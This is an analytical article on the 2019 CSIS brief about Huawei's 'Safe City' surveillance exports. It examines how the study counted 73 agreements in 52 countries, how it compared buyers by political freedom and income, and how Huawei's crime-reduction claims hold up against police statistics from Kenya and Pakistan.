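# "Watching Huawei's 'Safe Cities'": the 2019 CSIS study of Huawei's surveillance exports

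## What Huawei sells as a "Safe City" and what the study asked

"Watching Huawei's 'Safe Cities'" is a short policy brief about the public-security systems that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sells to governments and cities around the world. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin wrote it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which released it on 4 November 2019. The brief was part of the CSIS Reconnecting Asia Project, which Hillman directed and which also followed Chinese-backed ports, railways and undersea cables. "Safe City" is Huawei's name for a package that links cameras, recognition software, police communications and a command centre.

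For *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), Hillman and McCalpin examined 73 agreements in 52 countries. They found that Huawei's customers tended to be middle-income countries in Asia or Africa rated "partly free" or "not free" by Freedom House, a US organisation that grades countries on political freedom. They also found that the benefits Huawei advertised were hard to verify and in some cases appeared "grossly exaggerated". The "Safe City" label covered so many technologies that how a system was actually used could vary widely with local conditions.

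### How a Safe City works

Nairobi's police have used a Safe City system since 2014. Huawei built it with Safaricom, Kenya's leading mobile operator, to overcome the limits of an older radio network that carried only voice and text messages, according to *Safaricom*, a case study on Huawei's website.

The system has more than 1,800 cameras in the city centre and about 200 more at checkpoints. They send video over a private wireless broadband network to a command centre in the national police headquarters, where officers watch it around the clock. The network runs partly on Huawei's own variant of the 4G mobile standard and also connects 195 police posts and the devices that officers carry, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya smartens up on city communication*.

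When someone phones for help, a digital map in the command centre shows the caller's location and the community police, traffic police, fire crews and medical staff nearby. The operator chooses a unit to send and tracks it by satellite. The system has more than 7,000 handheld terminals, which officers at the scene can use to send video to the centre's large screens by pressing a button. The centre can then forward the video to police vehicles.

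Francois (2020), in *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya*, described how the system was used on 15 January 2019, when militants of the Somali group Al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi hotel. Command centre staff tracked responders in real time, dispatched them, and retraced the route of the attackers' vehicle. The account shows what the equipment does, but it is weak evidence that the system saved lives. The two people who vouched for its value that day were a Huawei public affairs director and a police officer who now works with the system but was still at police college at the time and watched the attack on television.

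None of these steps requires recognition software, but Huawei offers several kinds as additions. Facial recognition software measures the features of a face on camera and compares them with a database of stored images, and number-plate recognition does the same for vehicles. According to the brief, Huawei's other public-security products include crowd monitoring, the detection of noise and abandoned objects, and social media monitoring, which doesn't need street cameras.

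Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these functions a city has bought. Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a worldwide inventory for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses Nairobi under the heading of facial recognition, but the Huawei text it quotes there mentions only high-definition cameras and a command system. Hillman and McCalpin used this inventory as one of their sources.

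A count of "Safe Cities" includes packages that differ widely. In 2017 Huawei gave the northern French town of Valenciennes a showcase system, with better cameras and a command centre whose algorithms look for unusual movements and crowds forming. In Belgrade, the company's project called for 1,000 cameras with face and number-plate recognition at 800 locations, and Privacy International's *China expands Western surveillance via "safe city" programmes* reported a plan to extend the network to 8,000 cameras. Nairobi's purchase was largely a communications system for a police force that could not send video and, by Francois's account, sometimes took hours to answer a call.

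A Safe City agreement may cover a whole country, a single neighbourhood or a private commercial development. Huawei also changes its pitch by region. In a 2016 white paper that Feldstein summarised, it promoted Safe Cities to the Middle East as a way to prevent extremism and to Latin America as a way to reduce crime.

The related term "smart city" is broader and vaguer. It usually means sensors and software for managing traffic, energy use and city services, and may include policing. A Thai technology expert told Feldstein that the smart city in Phuket, which a minister had boasted about, turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists. Hillman and McCalpin therefore left out Huawei projects for purposes such as traffic or public Wi-Fi, unless they also included security products.

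### The Digital Silk Road

Safe Cities attracted attention in Washington partly because of the larger programme around them. Since 2013 China has financed and built infrastructure abroad under the Belt and Road Initiative. The digital part of that effort, the Digital Silk Road, covers telecoms networks, data centres, cables and surveillance systems. Hillman told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, in 2021 that even the traditional infrastructure projects "all have a digital component to them".

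Chinese state financing often comes with the equipment. Feldstein gave the example of Mauritius, whose government obtained long-term financing from China on the condition that it contract with Chinese firms, and then turned to Huawei to set up its Safe City. He thought these soft loans mattered most in countries like Kenya, Laos and Uganda, which might not have acquired the technology otherwise.

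Hillman and McCalpin thought Huawei could benefit commercially and strategically beyond any one contract. Cities in Asia and Africa are growing fast, and a country that has installed Huawei's equipment may find it too expensive to replace (known as lock-in). Huawei could then gain market share as those economies grow, spread its technical standards, and gain access to foreign data to improve its products. These were forecasts, and the brief cited no country that had tried to switch suppliers and failed.

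### The 2019 dispute over "exporting authoritarianism"

By the time the brief appeared, many American politicians and journalists were describing these sales as China "exporting authoritarianism". The phrase combines the claim that the equipment helps governments control their citizens with the claim that Beijing sells it for that purpose, to spread its own form of government.

Both came up on 16 May 2019 at the House Intelligence Committee's hearing *China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2019). The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, said that Huawei had installed Safe Cities in at least 46 countries and that the technology gave those countries the tools to "emulate Beijing's model of social and political control". Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose research was the source of Schiff's figure, testified that early forms of such systems were already helping the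 Chinese state suppress the largely Muslim Uighur population of Xinjiang.

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, told the committee that Chinese investment had made surveillance cheaper and easier for authoritarian governments, but that this was "not the same thing as an intentional effort" to remake them in China's image. She said China's leaders wanted above all to secure their own position. She added that local politics decides how a government uses such a system, and gave the example of Ecuador, where one government had installed a surveillance system with China's help. The next government, elected in 2017, was investigating the system's abuses and had invited *The New York Times* to review the records.

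Feldstein's inventory, published four months later, gave some support to each side. Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to at least 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50, far more than any other company. Some exports went to governments with very poor human rights records, such as those of Venezuela and Zimbabwe, that could not otherwise have obtained the technology. But US firms supplied 32 countries, and Saudi Arabia bought from British, Japanese and American companies as well as Huawei. Feldstein also found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies.

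Those last two percentages count against the simplest version of the story, in which one autocracy equips others. But they cover equipment from every supplier, so they cannot show which countries prefer Huawei. The inventory also recorded only whether a country had the technology, not whether its government used it lawfully. Feldstein remained unsure about Beijing's intentions. His interviews in Thailand found no sign of a concerted Chinese sales campaign, and one interior ministry official told him that Thais had to ask for the technology. That evidence comes from a single country, and Feldstein called for more research on the ground.

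### What the brief asked

Hillman and McCalpin acknowledged this dispute in their opening lines but spent most of the short paper on other matters. They wrote that most news coverage had been anecdotal and had focused on the systems' drawbacks, including harm to governance and human rights. They called that work critical but complained that the rest of Huawei's sales pitch had gone "largely unchecked".

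PBS's television report on the Philippines, *Is this Chinese technology a Trojan horse for spreading authoritarianism*, shows the gap they had in mind. A government official called the project's benefit to the country "immeasurable", while critics of President Duterte feared that the technology would strengthen a murderous crackdown on drugs. The report did not explain why a government would choose this product or whether it does what the seller promises.

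On the first question, the brief's main evidence was countries' income levels. Seventy-one percent of the agreements were in countries rated partly free or not free, and the same share were in middle-income countries. Hillman and McCalpin concluded that income appeared to predict adoption as strongly as political freedom did, and suggested that buyers value low prices and commercial promise as well as control. This explanation of buyers' motives is a hypothesis inferred from the pattern of agreements, because the study's public sources, such as company materials, government websites and news articles, rarely disclose why officials chose one bid over another.

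To assess whether the product works, "Watching Huawei's 'Safe Cities'" compared a Huawei claim about crime in Kenya with police figures and found that they did not match. Few had made this kind of comparison before.

They also asked for case studies of local institutions. Huawei's partners "are not blank canvases", they wrote, because laws, agencies and rival interest groups all affect how a system is used. They noted that several Western countries had tried Huawei's Safe City products and that many used similar technology from its competitors, so research could separate what is specific to Huawei from what is common to all such systems. Weiss had told Congress much the same about local politics.

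The authors described their results as "preliminary findings" and grounds for further research. One such study appeared in 2020, Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, in which the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens attributed the spread of the systems to both "push" factors, such as China's expanding geopolitical interests, and "pull" factors in the countries that buy them.

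### Huawei's account of its role

Huawei also holds that local authorities determine how a system is used and are responsible for that use. Adam Lane, the public affairs director who spoke to Francois about the hotel attack, said that the company's role in Kenya was to develop, install and maintain the technology as the National Police Service requested, while the police were responsible for operating it under their own policies and national law. He also said that the product could help prevent and respond to crime but could not address causes such as unemployment or drug use.

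Schiff used the same position to accuse Huawei. He told the hearing that Huawei's own officials had confirmed that they had no interest in guaranteeing civil liberties and privacy in the countries that buy their equipment.

How well Lane's division of labour holds in practice may vary by country. Feldstein wrote that Huawei offers continuing support to "set up, operate, and manage" its systems, which goes further than maintenance. He also cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that reported that Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia had helped officials spy on political opponents.

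### The brief in Hillman's work

Hillman developed the subject in a book, *The Digital Silk Road*, published in October 2021. He argued that China had become the leading supplier of digital infrastructure to the developing world, partly because of Western companies' mistakes, and that the United States should offer poorer countries better alternatives. Anwer (2023), reviewing the book for the website E-International Relations, found it well researched but thought that Hillman had focused too much on security and underplayed the value of cheap technology to developing countries. That objection applies less to the brief, which listed affordability as a reason to buy.

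Hillman left CSIS in 2022 and advised the US secretaries of state and then commerce until 2024, according to his Council on Foreign Relations profile, *Jonathan E. Hillman*. He is now a senior fellow at the council, a New York think tank. His recent work there tracks the US government's investments in companies, and the council published it in November 2026.

### From "Safe City" to "AI City"

Huawei's marketing has changed too. In 2026 it has promoted its city systems as "AI City", in which policing is one function among many. In March, Huawei (2026) and a partner, iSSTech, launched a "City Intelligent Agent" for city governance, safety and economic development. It has five layers: sensors, a network, a "brain" of AI models, specialised software agents that carry out tasks, and an assistant for users to talk to. Zhang (2026) reported in *数字中国AI CITY分论坛* ("Digital China AI City forum") that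 in April Huawei presented a second version of its AI City architecture at a forum in the Chinese city of Fuzhou.

The largest event took place in Shanghai on 17 September. More than 500 people attended, and Huawei founded an international alliance with 14 partners, including the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. The company's announcement, carried by IT168's *全球政府 AI CITY 创新峰会成功举办* (2026) ("Global Government AI City Innovation Summit successfully held"), was mostly about public services. Officials from Angola and Ethiopia spoke about online government and one-stop service centres. A Saudi official described a national centre that combines satellite images, scans from vehicles and hotline calls. The official said its software sorts incidents within seconds, with more than 80 percent accuracy.

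The Saudi design resembles Nairobi's. Sensors and phone calls feed a single centre that directs the response, though software now does some of the sorting and the incidents are municipal problems. Huawei still lists safety among the uses of its city systems, so the new name does not mean it has stopped selling surveillance. The name also does not show how much cities are buying. EconoTimes' *Huawei Launches AI City Alliance With 14 Partners at Shanghai Summit* (2026) noted that the company had disclosed no budget or timetable for the alliance and had named no contracts.

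## How the study counted agreements, and how others used the count

Huawei publishes totals for its Safe City business but does not list the individual deals. In June 2019 it declined to give Greitens, who wrote the Brookings paper on demand for these systems, the names of the 100 or more countries it said it served. Anyone who wants an independent count has to assemble it from public information, as Hillman and McCalpin did.

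### What counted as an agreement

The CSIS team searched open sources in English and Chinese, including news articles published through September 2019. They also drew on Feldstein's inventory and one by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). They used officials' attendance at Huawei's Safe City conferences to help decide which government websites to check.

The study counted an agreement if the parties explicitly called the project a "Safe City" or if the deal included at least one product from Huawei's public-security range, such as surveillance cameras or a command centre. It counted memoranda of understanding, which often don't commit anyone to buying anything, the same as signed contracts.

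Agreements can vary greatly in size, as two deals in the Philippines show. Huawei began with a Safe City project in Bonifacio, a business and residential district of Metro Manila, according to Greitens. In November 2018 the national government signed up for a 12,000-camera system costing close to $400 million. Under the CSIS rule, each deal would count as one agreement. In Pakistan, eight cities had contracted with Huawei by late 2019, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*. These could count as anywhere from one to eight agreements, depending on how officials arranged the contracts.

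Hillman and McCalpin's definition doesn't specify whether a deal that collapses still counts. *The New Big Brother* (2020), a report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democratic staff, reports that Kyrgyzstan's government withdrew from a $60 million Safe City project with Huawei in 2018 and later gave the first phase of a similar traffic-monitoring system to a Russian company. The figure of 73 is therefore best read as a count of deals that left a public record. The number of cities with a working system could be higher or lower.

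### Comparing the agreements with all countries

Hillman and McCalpin reported their results as percentages of agreements. The table below converts these percentages to approximate counts and shows each group's share of all countries for comparison. Those shares come from Freedom House's 2019 ratings of 195 countries for political freedom and the World Bank's 2019 classification of 218 economies for income.

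| Group | Share of agreements | Number out of 73 | Share of all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 29% | 21 | 44% |
| Partly free | 44% | 32 | 30% |
| Not free | 27% | 20 | 26% |
| Middle-income | 71% | 52 | 49% |
| Low- or high-income | 29% | 21 | 51% |

About 52 agreements (coincidentally also the number of countries in the study) were in countries rated partly free or not free. An even spread across the world's countries would have put about 41 there. This supports the brief's description of Huawei's customers as "non-liberal", but the difference is modest.

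The excess also comes almost entirely from the partly free countries. The not free countries have 27 percent of the agreements and make up 26 percent of all countries, so Huawei's agreements are about as common there as in the world as a whole. Free countries have about one agreement for every four countries, compared with two for every five among the not free. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that the harshest governments are the most eager buyers. It may partly reflect wealth, since many free countries are rich and can choose other suppliers.

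The comparison is rough. Hillman and McCalpin averaged each country's ratings from 2009 to 2018, while the table uses a single year for the world. A ten-year average also doesn't show how free a country was when it signed an agreement. The study counts agreements, not countries, so a country with several agreements counts several times. If Pakistan's eight cities were separate entries, one partly free, middle-income Asian country would make up 11 percent of the sample.

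CSIS reported that 59 percent of the agreements were in Asia (37 percent, or about 27) or sub-Saharan Africa (22 percent, or about 16). Sub-Saharan Africa has about a quarter of the world's countries, so its share of the agreements is slightly smaller than its share of countries. Feldstein, who found AI surveillance in less than one-quarter of the region's countries, called it a "laggard" and thought technological underdevelopment was the likely cause.

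### Does income predict adoption as well as freedom does?

Hillman and McCalpin remarked that income predicted adoption as strongly as political freedom did, but they gave no statistical model for this in the text on the CSIS website. They supported it there only by reporting the same share, 71 percent, for both income and political freedom.

The two groups have equal shares of the agreements but differ in size, so comparing their predictive power requires adjusting for the number of countries in each. Middle-income countries make up about half of the world's economies, while 56 percent of countries are partly free or not free. After this adjustment, income is a slightly better predictor. Middle-income countries have about two and a half times as many agreements per country as the rest, while partly free and not free countries together have about twice as many as free ones. This simple comparison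 supports the remark, which may even understate the role of income.

A harder problem is that income and freedom are related. Since 71 percent of the agreements are in middle-income countries and 71 percent are in countries that are less than free, between 42 and 71 percent must be in countries that are both. Separating the two influences would require comparing countries that signed with similar countries that did not, and allowing for factors such as population and the number of large cities. Feldstein found that 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets used AI surveillance, compared with 75 of all 176 countries he examined. This suggests that a country's size matters, because large countries tend to have large military budgets and more cities to police.

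Greitens's team collected its own data on which countries had adopted Chinese policing platforms since 2008. Her Brookings paper reported that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt them, as were countries of strategic importance to China. A country's level of democracy was not strongly correlated with adoption, which is consistent with the weak pattern in the CSIS figures. Greitens pointed to Safe City-type projects in France and Germany as well as in Laos and Saudi Arabia.

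The paper omits the statistics behind these findings, which Greitens offered on request as part of a book in progress. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper alone how much crime or strategic importance mattered. She also noted that the officials who decide on these systems are often mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety departments. They answer for local crime and jobs, and a national freedom rating may reveal little about their motives.

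In 2021 the same CSIS project applied its method to Huawei's cloud business. *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* identified 70 deals in 41 countries for data centres and online government services, signed between 2006 and April 2021. Hillman and McCalpin again wrote the study, according to VOA (2021), the US government's international broadcaster. They concluded that the buyers had the same characteristics as Safe City customers. Of the deals, 77 percent were in partly free or not free countries, and 72 percent were in middle-income countries.

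In the cloud study, Sub-Saharan Africa had 36 percent of the deals and Asia 20 percent, nearly the reverse of the regional pattern in the Safe City study. The cloud study also found that 57 percent of deals were in countries that were both middle-income and less than free, which is the overlap the earlier brief left out, or close to it. That implies about 20 percent were in less than free countries with low or high incomes, and about 15 percent were in free, middle-income countries.

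Countries that buy tax portals and data centres from Huawei look much like those that buy Safe City systems, so the profile of Safe City buyers may simply describe where Huawei does business with governments. This weakens the case that the profile shows a desire for surveillance. Some online government services, such as national identity systems, can also help a state watch its citizens, but many products in the cloud study, such as email and telephone services, have little to do with policing. The cloud study is weaker as confirmation of the method, because the same team ran it and again relied on Huawei's website, press reports and ASPI's data.

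### Why other counts differ

By the time Greitens's paper appeared in April 2020, published estimates of how many countries had bought such systems ranged from 18 to more than 100. The estimates differ mostly because each group counted different things.

| Source | Countries | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, 2018 | 18 | AI surveillance from Chinese companies, in 65 countries examined |
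| ASPI, April 2019 | 43 | Chinese surveillance technology |
| Feldstein, September 2019 | 50 | AI surveillance from Huawei |
| CSIS, November 2019 | 52 | Huawei Safe City agreements |
| Brookings, April 2020 | 80 | Police surveillance platforms from any Chinese company |
| Huawei, 2018 annual report | Over 100 | Huawei's "safe city solutions", in countries and regions |

Freedom House's figure is the lowest partly because Freedom House examined only 65 countries. When Feldstein looked at the same 65 about a year later, he found Chinese AI surveillance in 47 of them. He presented the increase as evidence of rapid spread. Some of the increase probably reflects a broader search, because most of his sources dated from 2017 to 2019, which overlaps with the period Freedom House covered.

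Greitens used a stricter definition than CSIS, requiring a platform that combined data from many sources and supported a command centre. A city that had only bought cameras did not qualify. She still found more countries than CSIS did, since she included other Chinese suppliers such as ZTE and Hikvision. Her team also searched in French and Spanish, which would have helped in West Africa and Latin America.

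Feldstein's count of 50 countries is close to the 52 in the CSIS brief, but this only weakly confirms either number, because Hillman and McCalpin used his inventory and ASPI's as sources. All the inventories also depend to some extent on what suppliers choose to publicise. Feldstein warned that Huawei may have an incentive to advertise its surveillance products while other companies keep theirs quiet. If so, Huawei's deals would be easier to find than its competitors'.

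Lists with similar totals can also include different countries. Feldstein (2020), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, named nine African countries with safe city systems. The former US diplomat David Shinn (2019), in *Huawei and African Safe Cities*, listed 16 African countries from the CSIS brief. Eight countries appear on both lists. Only Feldstein's includes Zambia, although it was one of the best-known cases at the time. Angola and Tunisia are among the eight countries that only Shinn lists. Feldstein had left both out of his 2019 inventory because he had found only circumstantial or anecdotal evidence of AI surveillance there.

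### Huawei's own totals

Huawei has published two different figures for its "safe cities." Bloomberg found 230 cities in 90 countries on the company's website in November 2019, but Huawei's 2018 annual report, published months earlier, gave more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions. The website figure may have been out of date. Greitens noted that 700 was triple the figure in Huawei's 2015 report, which would make the 2015 figure about 230.

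The "90 countries" figure may also be a misreading. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff quoted a *Foreign Policy* article about a Huawei study that has since been removed from the company's website. According to the article, the study described systems in 230 cities for more than 90 "national or regional governments". If some of those were regional, the number of countries would be lower.

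Huawei told Bloomberg Businessweek that its total was much larger than the CSIS brief's because it included equipment in other "tactical projects, not full Safe City projects". Huawei also counts each new phase of a project as an additional project.

This explains only part of the gap. Counting phases separately raises the number of projects but cannot add a country. Hillman and McCalpin's definition should not have excluded smaller projects either, since they counted any deal that included even one public-security product. The inclusion of Chinese cities accounts for some of the rest. The writer Samuel Woodhams reported that many of the 700 cities and regions were in China, whereas the brief was about sales abroad. But China is one country, so it cannot explain why Huawei claimed about twice as many countries as the researchers found. Deals that never became public, exaggeration, or both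 could account for the remainder.

Greitens thought the true number probably fell between the outside estimates and Huawei's, because the company had marketing reasons to overstate its popularity. That range is a reasonable rough guide, but the CSIS figure includes memoranda that may have led to nothing, so the number of working systems could be lower. Her own figure of 80 countries covers every Chinese supplier, so it cannot be used to check the range.

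### How others quoted the figures

The brief reached researchers and the press quickly. Greitens cited its figure of 52 countries within six months, and Bloomberg built much of its article around the findings. The brief's influence on the US government is harder to see. Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff published their report in July 2020, eight months after the brief. In their chapter on China's technology exports, they used Feldstein's figure of 50 countries and Huawei's figure of 230 cities, and did not cite the CSIS count. Feldstein didn't cite it either in his testimony to the US-China Commission, which advises Congress.

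Huawei's figure was older and larger than the study's, and some journalists repeated it without naming Huawei as the source. ANSA-AP (2019), for example, reported in October that "some 230 cities" used the system.

The most common mistake with the CSIS figure is to count agreements as places. *China-Technology Exports*, from the Indian think tank Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, refers to "more than 73 cities". Bloomberg wrote that CSIS had been able to verify only 73 "locales" and compared this with Huawei's figure of 230 cities. That comparison overstates the gap, because a single agreement can cover several cities or a whole country. "Verify" is also too strong, because CSIS searched public sources and counted a memorandum the same as a finished system.

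Shinn understated some of the African agreements by writing that Huawei had signed memoranda of understanding with all 16 countries, when some of the agreements were signed contracts. The China-Global South Project's *Huawei’s Surveillance Technology Program “Safe Cities” Now Active in 12 African Countries* overstated the agreements by treating every one as a system in use. The two totals are compatible, since Shinn included Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia, and the figure of 12 matches the number of sub-Saharan countries on his list.

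In December 2025 the blogger thegipster (2025) also used the count without its date. *The Huawei Dossier* listed 73 Safe City "surveillance systems" in 52 countries among the infrastructure China had built by 2023. Hillman and McCalpin had stopped collecting news articles in September 2019, so the figure leaves out anything Huawei sold over the next four years.

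## Whether the systems reduce crime

Huawei promises its customers less crime, more solved cases and faster emergency responses. Hillman and McCalpin cite examples of these claims from a Huawei presentation about an unnamed place, "XX Safe City". Huawei claimed that violent crime there had fallen by 15 percent and that the case clearance rate (the share of cases that police solve) had risen by 45 percent. It also claimed that the emergency response time had dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5 and that "citizen satisfaction" had risen from 60.2 percent to 98.3 percent.

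Nobody outside Huawei can check these figures, because the presentation gave no city, period or sources. Some of them are also ambiguous. A 45 percent increase in clearance could mean a rise from 20 to 29 percent of cases or from 20 to 65 percent. Police can also raise the clearance rate without solving more cases, by not registering those they are unlikely to solve. The figure for violent crime is not far-fetched, since careful studies of cameras in other cities have found falls of similar size, though mainly in the streets the cameras covered.

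### Huawei's figure for Kenya

For Kenya, the brief could compare a Huawei claim with official statistics. ITWeb Africa's *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa* reported the claim from a Huawei summit in Nairobi that the crime rate had dropped by 46 percent from 2014 to 2015 "in areas covered by the Safe City project", and cited the Kenyan police's annual report as the source.

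The National Police Service's *Crime Situation Report 2015* does not contain that figure. It breaks crime down by county, region, month and offence, but not by camera coverage. The police did not list the cameras among their measures against crime, and they recommended modernising the country's CCTV. They may have given Huawei the figure separately, since the company told Bloomberg Businessweek that its marketing relies on information from customers.

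Hillman and McCalpin replied that police statistics showed a smaller decrease in Nairobi and a slight increase in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment, but they gave no numbers. The police calculated a 40 percent fall for Nairobi, from 7,288 reported crimes to 4,383. This is fairly close to Huawei's figure of 46 percent, which doesn't fit Bloomberg's description of the decrease as "far less" than Huawei's.

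However, the police had earlier published a lower number for 2014. The Standard's *The 2014 national crime statistics* reported 6,732 crimes in Nairobi that year, and the national statistics bureau later used the same number, according to Nation's *Nairobi and Kiambu leading in crime, new report now shows*. Measured from that number, reported crimes in Nairobi fell by 35 percent. In Mombasa, they rose by 8 percent, from 2,946 to 3,194.

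These figures neither support nor disprove Huawei's claim. The claim concerns the areas with cameras, while the police figures cover whole cities. Crime could have fallen by 46 percent in central Nairobi, where most of the cameras are, and by less elsewhere. The brief's statement that the claim was "at odds with" public information is therefore slightly too strong.

### Nairobi after 2015

The fall in Nairobi did not last. The table below combines police figures, including those in the National Police Service's *Annual Crime Report 2016*, *Crime Situation Report 2017* and *Annual Crime Report 2018*, with later figures from the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Kenya Facts and Figures 2026*. It uses the lower of the two Nairobi figures for 2014.

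| Year | Reported crimes, Nairobi | Reported crimes, Kenya | Nairobi's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8,929 | 71,832 | 12.4% |
| 2014 | 6,732 | 69,376 | 9.7% |
| 2015 | 4,383 | 72,490 | 6.0% |
| 2016 | 4,954 | 76,986 | 6.4% |
| 2017 | 7,434 | 77,992 | 9.5% |
| 2018 | 7,128 | 88,268 | 8.1% |
| 2021 | 6,686 | 81,272 | 8.2% |
| 2022 | 8,512 | 88,083 | 9.7% |
| 2023 | 11,108 | 104,842 | 10.6% |
| 2024 | 9,717 | 101,220 | 9.6% |
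| 2025 (provisional) | 9,958 | 96,038 | 10.4% |

The brief noted that reported crime in Nairobi was higher in 2017 than before the system arrived. It was about 10 percent above the 2014 figure of 6,732, but only 2 percent above the alternative figure of 7,288. Huawei's equipment was installed during 2014, so the last full year without it was 2013. Reported crime in 2017 was 17 percent lower than in 2013.

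Later comparisons depend just as much on the starting year. *Nairobi led in crime as cases surged in 2024* (Kipkemoi, 2025) measured the city's rise from 2020, when police recorded 5,844 crimes. The 2024 total was 66 percent higher than in 2020 but 9 percent higher than in 2013.

Mombasa had 2,541 reported crimes in 2025, 14 percent fewer than in 2014, according to *Revealed* (Gumbihi 2026). Nairobi's total rose by 48 percent over the same period. The totals alone therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the system works.

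### Why these comparisons do not show cause

To judge the system's effect, a researcher has to estimate how much crime there would have been without it, usually by tracking similar places that did not get the system. Neither Huawei nor CSIS had such a comparison group. Both compared crime in a place with earlier crime in the same place, which attributes the effects of any other changes to the system.

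The police figures suggest that much besides the Safe City system changed in these years. Reported crime in Nairobi had already fallen by at least 18 percent in 2014, so part of the 2015 fall may have continued an earlier trend. In Kenya's Eastern region, which had no Safe City, reported crime fell by 32 percent in 2014 and then rose by 72 percent in 2015. Swings that large probably reflect changes in how police record crime as well as changes in crime itself. Nairobi's 50 percent jump came in 2017, an election year. According to the police, some crimes rose and others fell that year depending on the local political climate.

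Population growth can also raise the number of crimes each year, even if every resident's risk stays the same. The police publish crime rates per 100,000 people, but these don't account for any growth in Nairobi between 2015 and 2016, because the police used the same population, 3,138,369, for both years.

The rest of Kenya can serve as a crude comparison group. Nairobi's share of the country's reported crime fell from 9.7 percent in 2014 to 6.0 percent in 2015, but returned to 9.5 percent by 2017 and was 10.4 percent in 2025. Nairobi did much better than the rest of the country for about two years, but the growth in its reported crime since 2014 has otherwise been close to the national trend. The cameras may have had a temporary effect, but a temporary change in policing or in how crimes were recorded would produce the same pattern.

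At the time, the police credited the cameras for Nairobi's improvement, according to the Nation's *Kilifi leads in murders while Nairobi has most crimes, police report says*. The newspaper also linked a 36 percent fall in theft from buildings to increased surveillance in the capital. But the police report gives that figure for the whole country, where such thefts fell from 352 to 224 after rising 81 percent the year before.

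### The defence of the Kenyan system

Huawei told Bloomberg that comparing crime statistics from before and after an installation can be misleading, because its technology greatly increases the ability to analyse crime rates and police performance. If officers start to record crimes they previously missed, the total can rise even when crime does not. This is a reasonable objection to treating Nairobi's later figures as evidence of failure, although Huawei offered no evidence that recording had improved there. The same objection applies to Huawei's claim of a 46 percent drop, which is also a before-and-after comparison.

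Thomas Lynch, an analyst at the research firm IHS Markit who had visited Nairobi before and after the installation, told Francois that the system had "decreased crime significantly", acted as a deterrent and made people feel safer moving around the city. He also said it was helping the police capture evidence and bring more people to justice, which could be true even if crime did not fall. The article gives no arrest, conviction or survey figures to support his claims.

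At the Nairobi summit, Dean Yu, the head of Huawei Kenya, said that criminals now feared the cameras and that car theft and pickpocketing had declined. In the category that covers vehicle theft, police recorded 189 thefts in Nairobi in 2015, 195 in 2016 and 273 in 2017. Any decline in car theft therefore probably came early and did not last.

### Who repeated the comparison

Several writers have since used the brief's Kenyan comparison to question surveillance in Africa. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* (Jili, 2022), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, added that reported crime rose in both Nairobi and Mombasa in 2017 and 2018. The official figures contradict part of this, since Mombasa's total fell by 6 percent in 2017 and Nairobi's fell by 4 percent in 2018.

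Coda Story, an online magazine, repeated the comparison and reported that Huawei had removed the 46 percent claim from its website. It also cited the Edgelands Institute, which studies digital surveillance in cities and in 2023 found little evidence linking the technology to lower crime in Kenya. In a 2022 survey by Kenya's National Crime Research Centre, also cited by Coda Story, only 4.2 percent of respondents named technology such as CCTV as an effective way to reduce crime, while a majority named community policing as the most effective. The survey is a useful check on Lynch's impression of public confidence, but it measures opinion rather than the systems' effect on crime. Neither Jili nor Coda Story presented an evaluation with a comparison group.

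### Pakistan

Bloomberg made a similar comparison for Pakistan, which the brief had not done. Islamabad completed a Huawei system with 1,950 cameras in 2016 for about $100 million. In 2019, a police official told a visiting Chinese delegation that thefts, robberies and terrorism had declined sharply soon after the system was completed. According to official statistics, robberies, burglaries and thefts fell by 6.7 percent in 2016 and by less in the following period, but by 2018 they were 24 percent above their 2015 level. Total crime rose by 33 percent in 2018. Murders, burglaries and robberies fell in the first eight months of 2019.

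Half of Islamabad's cameras were out of order, according to a legislative committee, so these figures partly describe a system that was not running as designed. They also lack a comparison group. Bloomberg noted that crime had risen by 11 percent across Pakistan since 2015, which suggests that some of Islamabad's increase was unrelated to its cameras.

The evidence for Lahore, the capital of Punjab province, was weaker still. Bloomberg reported that total crime in Punjab rose by 6.5 percent in 2016, when Lahore installed 8,000 cameras, stayed about the same in 2017 and rose by 1.3 percent in 2018. But the police did not provide separate figures for Lahore, and the total for a large province can easily hide a change in one city.

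In *Use of Technology to Fight Crimes in Lahore and Karachi*, Feroze (2024), a Pakistani civil servant, reported that registered street crimes in Lahore itself rose nearly tenfold, from 3,687 in 2014 to 35,573 in 2023. In Karachi, which had some police cameras but no full Safe City, they rose by 54 percent. Feroze concluded that Lahore's Safe City project had not reduced street crime.

The numbers are too unreliable to show whether the systems reduce crime. Lahore's total rose by 265 percent in 2021, but Feroze warned that police often refuse to register property crimes because their superiors judge them by crime statistics. If police began registering more of these crimes, that could account for much of the increase. The starting date is also uncertain. Feroze counted from the official launch in January 2018, but Bloomberg dated the cameras to 2016. Street crime fell by 32 percent in 2017,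 which was before the system started by Feroze's date but after it started by Bloomberg's.

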